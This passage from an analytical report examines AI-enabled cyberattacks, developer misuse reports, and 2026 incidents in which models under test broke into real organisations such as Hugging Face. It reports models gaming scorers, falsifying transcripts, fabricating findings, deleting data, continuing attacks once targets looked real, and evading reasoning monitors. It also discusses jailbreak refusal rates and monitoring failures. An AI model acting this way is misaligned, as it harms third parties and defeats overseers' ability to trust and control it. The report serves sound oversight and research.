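The report also describes requests arriving at several per second at times, which is too fast for a person to have typed each command. It treats this pace as proof that the model was working autonomously, but ordinary scanning programs are at least as fast, so the pace alone can't show how much of the work required judgment from Claude.

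Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors may partly explain why so few of the 30 or so attempted intrusions succeeded, though Anthropic didn't say how many failed because of them and how many because the targets were well defended.

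### The dispute over the report

Security researchers mainly complained that nobody could check Anthropic's account. The report left out technical indicators, such as an attacker's network addresses or file fingerprints, which reports of this kind normally include so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same intruder. It also named no victims and didn't explain how the company had concluded that the Chinese state was responsible. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic referred to the same campaign as "suspected" state-sponsored.

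Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, thought the missing indicators suggested that Anthropic didn't want others to test its claims. He also expected existing defences to catch the tools involved, which were mostly free and well known. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security firm, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Daniel Card, another security specialist, called the report "marketing guff", and others pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest. Anthropic ended the report by recommending that security teams adopt AI, and wrote that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it "crucial" for defence.

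Anthropic said it had published the case to help others strengthen their defences. It also said it had notified the authorities and industry partners, and shared information with affected organisations where it considered this appropriate. If so, some outsiders received evidence, although they haven't publicly confirmed the account. Because the attackers relied heavily on standard tools, a list of indicators of compromise might have been less useful than usual to other defenders.

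The commercial argument isn't decisive either, because a company looking for publicity would be unlikely to announce that foreign spies had fooled its product or that the product had invented some of its results. The campaign probably happened roughly as described. The figure of 80 to 90% deserves much less confidence, because only Anthropic has seen the records behind it and there is no standard way to measure "tactical work".

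Several of the campaigns in Anthropic's September 2026 report are easier to check than GTG-1002 was, because Anthropic published indicators for them. It also noted that Microsoft had described part of one of them two months before the report.

### The reports of 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) still described attackers who typically combined AI with more traditional tools and sometimes used different models at different stages. Google said the same month it had not yet seen government-backed hackers achieve a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, covered two propaganda operations, one Russian and one Iranian, rather than hacking.

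Anthropic published the only broad numerical study of misuse by attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

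Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They took this as a sign that AI was making sophisticated attacks easier.

That may be right, but they acknowledged that better detection could explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and accounts that do more tend to leave more detail. Even with no increase in attackers, the share of risky accounts would have risen if Anthropic had started blocking minor offenders sooner, before they left much of a record.

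The scores are more useful for comparing accounts. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used about 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attacks, fewer than some low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues concluded that the danger came from how the group had set up Claude to carry out many steps in sequence. This is consistent with the results from simulated networks, where models that were good at single steps often failed to combine them.

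Anthropic's September report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and its largest intrusion cases were as follows.

| Operators | Organisations targeted | Outcome reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state espionage group | More than 20 | Took email from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 | Took student data from an education company and citizen records from a government agency; found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
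| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | No total given | Took login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 | Got inside at least 14 |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Stole one AI vendor's access keys; failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |

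CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) says that the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that the group had only scouted or that appeared only in its plans.

In most of the operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated attacks. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) described a shift in the human role, often from hands-on operator to overseer. But Anthropic noted that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. More autonomy lets an attacker target more victims at lower cost, but it doesn't necessarily make any single attack worse.

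Anthropic went further and claimed that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases only partly support this. Anthropic linked the Russian group to Midnight Blizzard, a state espionage group that was already skilled. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. One member of the Chinese group had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The French activist fits the claim best, since one person reached at least 14 organisations. But the activist also built some custom tools, and Anthropic doesn't say what the activist could do before using Claude.

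### What the reports can't measure

These reports are good evidence that a particular use occurred, but not of how common it is, because the developer doesn't know how many attackers it has missed. The French activist's campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate users. An attacker who hides among paying customers and does nothing conspicuous may never be caught. On the other hand, publishing only the most striking cases makes the average misuse look more dangerous than it is.

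It is even harder to know what the attackers would have done without a model. Anthropic's report defines uplift as how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and tries to judge this by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. That definition is sensible, but nobody observes the attack that would have happened otherwise. Meta's trial had the same people attack machines with and without Llama 3, but misuse cases offer no such comparison. For example, the model saved the ShinyHunters affiliates time if they would have stolen the same tokens in a fortnight using scripts, but it caused the theft if they would otherwise have given up.

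One company cannot see what happens on another's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described operators who appeared to have used, or tried to use, models from both OpenAI and another American developer. A group that OpenAI bans may continue on another service, and OpenAI would still count the ban as a success.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger gap. When attackers run a model on their own computers, its developer cannot read their conversations or ban their accounts. On AISI's cyber tests, the best of these models were only months behind closed ones. Careful attackers have reason to accept a slightly weaker model for the privacy, so hosted services may increasingly catch only the careless ones. If so, a fall in reported misuse would not show that actual misuse had fallen.

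### Did misuse trail the tests?

Developers publish misuse reports some time after the events they describe. Anthropic took about two months to publish the GTG-1002 case, and its September 2026 report includes activity from December 2025. Allowing for that delay, whether misuse came before or after testing depends on which test it is compared with.

| Published | Conclusion about misuse | Test results by then |
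|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI: limited, incremental help | Experts had found GPT-4 poor at building exploits |
| October 2024 | OpenAI: no meaningful breakthroughs | GPT-4o had solved 1% of OpenAI's professional-level puzzles |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: no new tactics | o3 had solved 59% of them in April |
| November 2025 | Anthropic: Claude did most of the tactical work in real intrusions | No model had completed AISI's simulated corporate network |
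| September 2026 | Anthropic: agents carried out or coordinated most of the selected operations | Mythos Preview had completed two of AISI's simulated networks |

Reported misuse lagged behind what models could do in tests of individual skills. Models could exploit known flaws in 2024 and solve most professional-level puzzles by the spring of 2025, but that autumn OpenAI was still reporting that attackers used old methods. Attackers had to learn how to use the models and build tools around them, as the testers had done.

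GTG-1002 was already using Claude to break into real organisations in September 2025, but Irregular later found that GPT-5.2-Codex still couldn't reliably carry out a multi-stage operation by itself. These findings are consistent because the models in the tests worked alone, whereas GTG-1002's operators stepped in at the important moments, checked Claude's claims and could move on when a target proved too difficult. Success against a handful of 30 organisations was apparently enough for them, though the same success rate would look weak on a benchmark.

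An assessment based only on what a model can do alone may therefore come too late to warn of what it can do under competent human supervision. Anthropic's other evidence gave more warning. The company wrote that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and that it had already argued that models had become genuinely useful for both attack and defence. It was still surprised by how quickly attackers used those capabilities at scale.

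Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, up to August 2026, although their cards reported far greater ability than those of the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that attackers did use. Anthropic credits its safeguards. Those and its limits on who could use Mythos probably both helped. But the models had been available for only a few months, so some misuse may not yet have been detected. Anthropic did not detect GTG-1002 until mid-September 2025, on models that were already in wide use.

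## Real systems breached by models under test

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were trying to complete exercises. Unlike in the misuse cases, where a person used a model to attack chosen victims, nobody had selected these organisations as targets.

### What OpenAI's agents reached

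On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws. Within days, some were attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for its messaging platform. They also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Separately, agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

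The Hugging Face breach is the best confirmed of the 2026 breaches because the company detected it independently. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged responsibility on 21 July and later added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

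Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 full transcripts. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated with each other, and about 700 joined the attack.

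The investigation did not check OpenAI's own report, and OpenAI could remove non-public details, though the investigators said that any important removals were marked in the text. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they said those agents were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, the agent under test had falsified part of the record of what it did. The falsifications were small, but they make transcripts less reliable as evidence of a model's abilities.

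OpenAI thought the agents were mainly looking for solutions to their tasks, while the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, thought they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Either way, the agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 (of ExploitGym's 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The attack did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer by other means but wrongly expected the scorer to reject it.

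### The other three developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems in six of those runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, and disclosed the fourth incident in September.

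| Model | Runs | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Systems belonging to third parties | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth; the model broke in after failing to abandon its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data; it also deleted records | Recognised the company as real and continued |
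| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 outside systems, which ran a malicious software package it had published; through one of them, a security company's database | Reasoned that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's web application | Stopped |

Outsiders have confirmed much less about these breaches than about the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed the first three with Irregular, the company that had built the tests. By the July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. In September METR agreed to investigate all four incidents.

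Meta disclosed the least. It said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement brief and vague. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. One of them said the model had changed the hacked company's internal systems.

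Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Google confirmed this only in September, after a newspaper reported it. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Gemini got in through weak or exposed passwords and stopped each time before doing further damage. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that it took no information. Google said it had not needed to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked.

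There may well be other cases. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* notes that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki, and that OpenAI did not disclose the incident until Reuters reported it. According to The Decoder, METR has asked developers to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, preferably by independent researchers.

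### What real targets add to the test results

Hugging Face's network was a real one, with no planted route to a goal and no guarantee that any route existed. OpenAI says that its models found new ways in without seeing the source code. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, this one also had people defending it, who caught the agents, but only after the agents had reached dozens of servers. OpenAI concluded that capabilities measured in simulations "do apply in real-world settings". That seems right for these models, although one breach can't show how often such an attack would succeed.

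The breach is better evidence of what a group of agents can do than of what one can do alone, which is what most benchmarks measure. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached some milestones together that none could have reached alone, partly because some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. OpenAI also said the agents behind most of the activity used an "incredibly large" amount of reasoning. An attacker with enough money could also run hundreds of agents, so the group result may be a better indication of the danger.

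The other developers' cases are weaker evidence of skill. Anthropic found only basic techniques and no complex vulnerabilities in its first three incidents. Its internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, which suggests that the target was unusually easy, not that the model could have entered any network it chose. Meta said its own case did not involve an advanced attack. But weakly defended organisations are common, and these breaches fit the NCSC's suspicion that the newest models could get into some of them unaided.

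These incidents are hard to convert into a rate. Anthropic's first count of six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But the 141,006 runs include every one in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The rate could be far higher among runs in which it had access and ran out of legitimate options. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 700 attackers would be 3.5% of them, but the agents influenced one another, so their decisions were not independent. The published accounts of the Meta and Google cases don't include the number of runs that ended without a breach.

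OpenAI and Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the company's first three incidents. Both findings come from tests the developers ran themselves after the incidents. They offer some reassurance about ordinary use, but developers often run models without those protections.

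### From "operational failure" to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude often described the real systems in its written reasoning as part of a simulation. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

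Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September, after rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents, sometimes with edited evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when it was clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped in July went on attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by chance. Opus 4.7, however, attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised it to. Anthropic now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also admitted that its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

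Google's view in September was close to Anthropic's in July. Its vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that Gemini had believed the websites were part of its test, and Google saw no sign of the model acting against its training. Gemini stopped in all three incidents, but by the method used for AISI's ranges, that result is consistent with a model that stops as little as 29% of the time. Gemini had also broken in before it stopped. Google may be right, but it would need reruns like Anthropic's to show it.

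Anthropic also raised its published risk estimate. Its card for Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeated its assessment that Fable 5, another of its models, posed "very low" alignment risk. By coincidence, Anthropic identified the first three incidents the same day. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures" about models' behaviour in cyber evaluations.

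This reflected a loss of confidence more than a finding that the new models were worse. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were willing to about 30% of the time. Anthropic was cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in this test.

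In the assessment that rated Astra Critical, OpenAI said severe cyber harm could come from malicious people using the model or from the model taking unauthorised actions with no malicious user involved. The 2025 framework already required safeguards against misalignment for High models in wide internal use, but OpenAI now treated the second risk as a cyber danger alongside hackers, and applied it to development as well as release. For Astra, it added monitoring that reads the model's reasoning and can stop actions that look unauthorised.

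### Should a capability verdict depend on what a model tends to do?

Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, had no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI found it much less inclined to misbehave than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part. In a test based on the breach, run without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of trials, and Astra in none. Lowering Astra's capability rating because of that result would have hidden what the model could do for an attacker, since a malicious user or someone who stole the model would supply the intent.

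A model's inclinations are also less stable than its skills. If different instructions and software can make OpenAI's models a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure, a capability rating that included this tendency would change whenever someone edited the instructions. This is a good reason to judge capability and inclination separately.

Capability can't be completely separated from behavior, because a model's capability score depends partly on how it behaves. Opus 4.7, for example, gave up early on some ExploitGym tasks, while OpenAI's agents got as far as they did at Hugging Face partly because they rarely gave up. If a developer trains a model to stop when a task looks impossible, its scores may fall even though its knowledge of hacking hasn't changed.

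Inclination belongs in the risk verdict, where it has to be combined with capability. The expected number of unauthorised intrusions is

runs × share of runs in which the model tries × share of tries that succeed.

If a model tries to break into a real system in 1 run out of 1,000 and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, it would cause about one intrusion in 100,000 runs. A second model that tries a tenth as often but succeeds 40% of the time would cause about four. A company could therefore face more incidents even if each new model attempts intrusions less often than the last, provided the success rate rises faster than the attempt rate falls.

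Even a result of zero doesn't rule out many attempts across a large number of runs. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of trials Astra had in the test based on the breach. If there were 1,000, zero attempts would be consistent with a true rate of almost 0.4%, or up to about 370 attempts in 100,000 equally tempting runs. Most real work would be much less tempting than an impossible hacking exercise, so the rate there should be far lower, but nobody has measured it.

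Developers also measure inclination less reliably than capability. They can test whether an exploit works, but to judge a model's intentions they often have to read its written reasoning. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

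## Forecasts and declarations of high and critical capability

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, less than nine months after it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. The statements it made in between sound similar but make different claims. A forecast is about models that nobody has tested yet. A precautionary classification is about a tested model, and means only that the developer couldn't rule out that it had reached a given level. A positive finding means that the developer believes it has.

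A precautionary classification can result from weak tests as easily as from a strong model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is above a threshold. Every model above the threshold would pass the company's automated tests, but so would 40% of the models below it. If the new model passes, the chance rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 52%.

That chance is much too high to ignore but only about even, so it justifies taking precautions but not concluding that the model is above the threshold. Suppose experts then give the model a harder task, which 80% of models above the threshold would complete but only 5% of those below it. If the model succeeds, the chance that it is above the threshold rises to about 94%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two tests don't share the same faults. However, OpenAI's conclusions about Astra went through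 roughly these two stages.

| Date | Statement | Kind | Evidence that carried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI: o3 and o4-mini are below High | Finding that a level was not reached | Neither completed a simulated network unaided |
| 2025 | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro is at an alert threshold but below the level itself | Early warning | Google's own tests of cyber skills |
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI: coming models could reach High | Forecast | Rising capture-the-flag scores |
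| January 2026 | Sam Altman: OpenAI will reach High soon | Forecast | No new results |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | Precaution | Results that left High possible, without definitive proof |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic: Mythos Preview withheld from general release | Decision without a threshold | Unknown flaws found and exploited in real software |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI: cannot rule out Critical for Astra | Precaution | Internal tests and expert assessments |
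| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI: Astra is Critical | Positive finding | Expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system, plus exploit benchmarks |
| 5 November 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber is Critical | Positive finding | Better results than Astra's on most cyber tasks |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are Critical | Positive finding | Exploits for recent browser flaws; for Astra, also Irregular's tests |

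### One label for very different models

OpenAI rated every model below High throughout 2025. GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November therefore had the same formal status, although GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of puzzles and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. Under the framework it used before April 2025, OpenAI could have marked such a change by moving a model from Low to Medium. Under the new one, readers had to rely on the wording that accompanied the rating, such as the description of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "very capable".

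Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for the company's first level of cyber uplift, but not the level itself. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. In November 2025 it concluded the same about Gemini 3 Pro. Alerts are useful as warnings, but readers can't tell from these two whether Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the level than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, which is consistent with Google's view that it had not reached the level.

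### The forecasts and the first High classification

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) said the company was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'". Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported this as a warning that upcoming models were likely to pose a high risk, which is a stronger claim, because a company can sensibly plan for something it considers improbable. Axios' reading was still reasonable, because CTF scores had risen steeply and OpenAI also said it expected the recent trend to continue.

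The trend in CTF scores supported the forecast less than it appeared to, because a higher score doesn't show that a model can run a whole operation or exploit real software, the two routes to High. OpenAI also described High more loosely in this post than in its framework. The post included models that could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, whereas the framework's examples require the model to automate them. A model that only made experts faster would fit the post's description but might not meet the framework's threshold.

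The forecast was hard to prove wrong because it said only that each new model *could* reach High. OpenAI placed its next programming model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High later that month, which was consistent with the forecast. The post was more useful as a list of preparations. OpenAI announced that it would soon offer vetted access to defenders and set up an advisory council of security practitioners. It was already working with expert teams whose job was to try to get past all of its defences. In January 2026 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, made a firmer prediction, writing that OpenAI was going to reach High soon.

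On 5 February, 57 days after the forecast, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold but could not rule it out. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the first general-purpose model to have the safeguards for High cyber capability. This probably affected the public more than the February change, since people used the new model for all kinds of work.

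OpenAI's wording gradually became more certain. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI was still "treating" all three models in the family as High. By August, it wrote that it had "assessed" previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High threshold. The firmer word seems justified for Sol, given what the model did in Irregular's tests and at Hugging Face. But a reader of the August post could easily conclude that OpenAI had also established that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, which OpenAI had specifically declined to say.

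The GPT-5.6 card also explains why those models were not classified as Critical. In testing, Sol and its mid-sized sibling Terra could find vulnerabilities and produce pieces of exploits, but they could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Because this is a negative finding, its reliability depends on the quality of the tests. It held up fairly well in December, when AISI ran Sol on its Zero Energy network and Sol failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls Sol the control model in that test.

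### Anthropic withholds a model without a threshold

Anthropic had no cyber threshold in its 2025 policy and announced none in its 2026 rewrite. In April 2026 it nevertheless imposed the most severe restriction any developer had yet placed on a model because of cyber capability. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work. Anthropic wrote that the decision was "largely due to" the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, and added in a footnote that it "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

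In the policy assessment in the same card, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low". The assessment covered known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and the automation of research, but not cyberattacks. So Anthropic withheld a model that its formal process had cleared without examining the danger that worried the company most.

Anthropic based the decision on the model's work on real software, not on CTF scores. It reasoned that the same skills would speed up attacks if everyone had them, so defenders should get them first.

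The card gives less detail on what would have to change before a general release, but it describes the likely safeguards. Anthropic monitored its partners' use for three categories of activity: plainly prohibited work, such as developing computer worms; high-risk work with some legitimate uses, such as writing exploits; and common work with some potential for harm, such as looking for vulnerabilities. It didn't block any of these for its partners, but for models on general release it planned to block the prohibited work and most of the high-risk work. So Anthropic expected to release models with strong cyber skills once it had better controls.

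Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. It was Anthropic's first such review.

OpenAI had a formal threshold, treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in March, and released it widely with safeguards. Anthropic had no such threshold but held back Mythos Preview. This suggests that a formal classification is a poor guide to how widely a model will be available. It doesn't show that Anthropic was the more cautious company, because Mythos Preview was probably much more capable than GPT-5.4 Thinking.

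### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It based this on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the conclusion was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. OpenAI nonetheless tightened security around the model, began monitoring all of its work as an agent, and paused any activity that didn't meet the new standard.

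OpenAI took 25 more days to reach a positive finding. It said it had gathered more evidence in that time and based its conclusion on all of it together, but it did not say how much weight it gave each part. The ExploitBench results could not have supported the finding alone, because they mostly concerned flaws that were already public. Only the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system directly address the Critical definition's requirement for zero-day exploits.

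Outside evidence was less conclusive at the time. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A reader with only Irregular's report could reasonably have stayed at "cannot rule out". AISI's result on Zero Energy supports the Critical rating, with the reservations that apply to that network, but it came three months after OpenAI had decided.

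Anthropic's evidence for Mythos Preview in April was similar. The model had found, and in many cases exploited, zero-days in operating systems and browsers "with minimal human steering". If such evidence was enough for OpenAI to call Astra Critical, Mythos Preview might also have qualified under OpenAI's framework five months earlier. Astra did much better on ExploitBench, though, and neither company published enough about its discoveries for an outsider to tell whether Mythos Preview met OpenAI's Critical threshold.

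### What delayed Astra

*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the model was late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because the company then took extra time over safety. The Critical rating was therefore only part of the reason. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks afterward, including some of Astra's. It held back some larger training runs for longer, but those were for future versions. OpenAI had never announced a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was or how much of it was due to each cause.

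OpenAI paused work on the model that did not meet its new controls and continued smaller-scale work under stricter ones. In its framework, OpenAI commits to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it is unclear whether this commitment applies when the company merely cannot rule out that a model is Critical.

On 1 September OpenAI said Astra was coming soon but, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), declined to give a time frame. It released the model two days later. Its case for release depended on the safeguards. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini noted that the other 8.5% worked. The share of real attackers who would succeed could be lower, because these prompts were deliberately difficult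 and the model's refusals are only one layer of protection, or higher, because a persistent attacker can try more than one prompt.

OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers that included the US government and critical infrastructure operators. It also warned ordinary customers that the new checks might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

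### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2

On 5 November, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, up from the High rating it had given the predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, The Indian Express reported. The change was unsurprising because GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra, which was already rated Critical, and its further training in security work was unlikely to move it below that threshold.

GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Help Net Security also reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks, even when tasks that Astra refused were excluded. Without that exclusion, a security model can appear more skilled than a general one just because it refuses fewer tasks. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber first to selected customers in the strictest tier of its vetted access programme, and opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to everyone in that tier on the same day.

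OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned update in between, for reasons unrelated to a capability threshold. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November, in a large version called Astra and a lighter one called Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card as determining that both meet the Critical threshold. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's internal test of browser flaws disclosed between June and August, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, Sol in 50.5% and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%. The flaws had been public for longer by the time GPT-6.2 came out, so leaked answers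 may have helped the newer models.

Sol costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra did, and it beat Astra on one of the tests that OpenAI had cited when it first declared a model Critical. In eleven weeks, OpenAI went from having a single Critical model, which it had delayed for safety work, to selling a Critical model for everyday tasks.

Irregular's results for GPT-6.2 Astra did not resolve the earlier disagreement. The model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious phone app read private data without permission. But the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved, and no model successfully attacked a fully protected target.

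OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on both models. Infobae reports that OpenAI admitted they are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. In early tests they had also been easier to trick into breaking their rules, and OpenAI adjusted what they would refuse. Their safety for general release therefore depends more on the restrictions than GPT-6 Astra's did, a difference that their shared Critical label does not show.

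### From scores to expert judgement

In 2024 OpenAI could justify a Low rating with a single CTF result. By December 2025 CTF scores were enough for a forecast but no longer enough for a verdict, and in 2026 the most important evidence came from specialists who chose real targets and checked what the model did to them. The first verdict on GPT-4 had also depended on experts, but they gave an overall impression of how helpful the model was, while the experts who assessed Astra could see whether an exploit worked.

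This makes the individual facts more reliable but the overall verdict harder to check. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but a developer can't publish an exploit for an unpatched browser, and usually doesn't name the browser. Outsiders have to wait for the software's makers to fix the flaw and confirm it. Exploits also can't be used to determine what the framework means by "many" or "hardened". OpenAI's safety panel has to judge that itself, and readers see only its conclusion.

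### Did the declarations come late?

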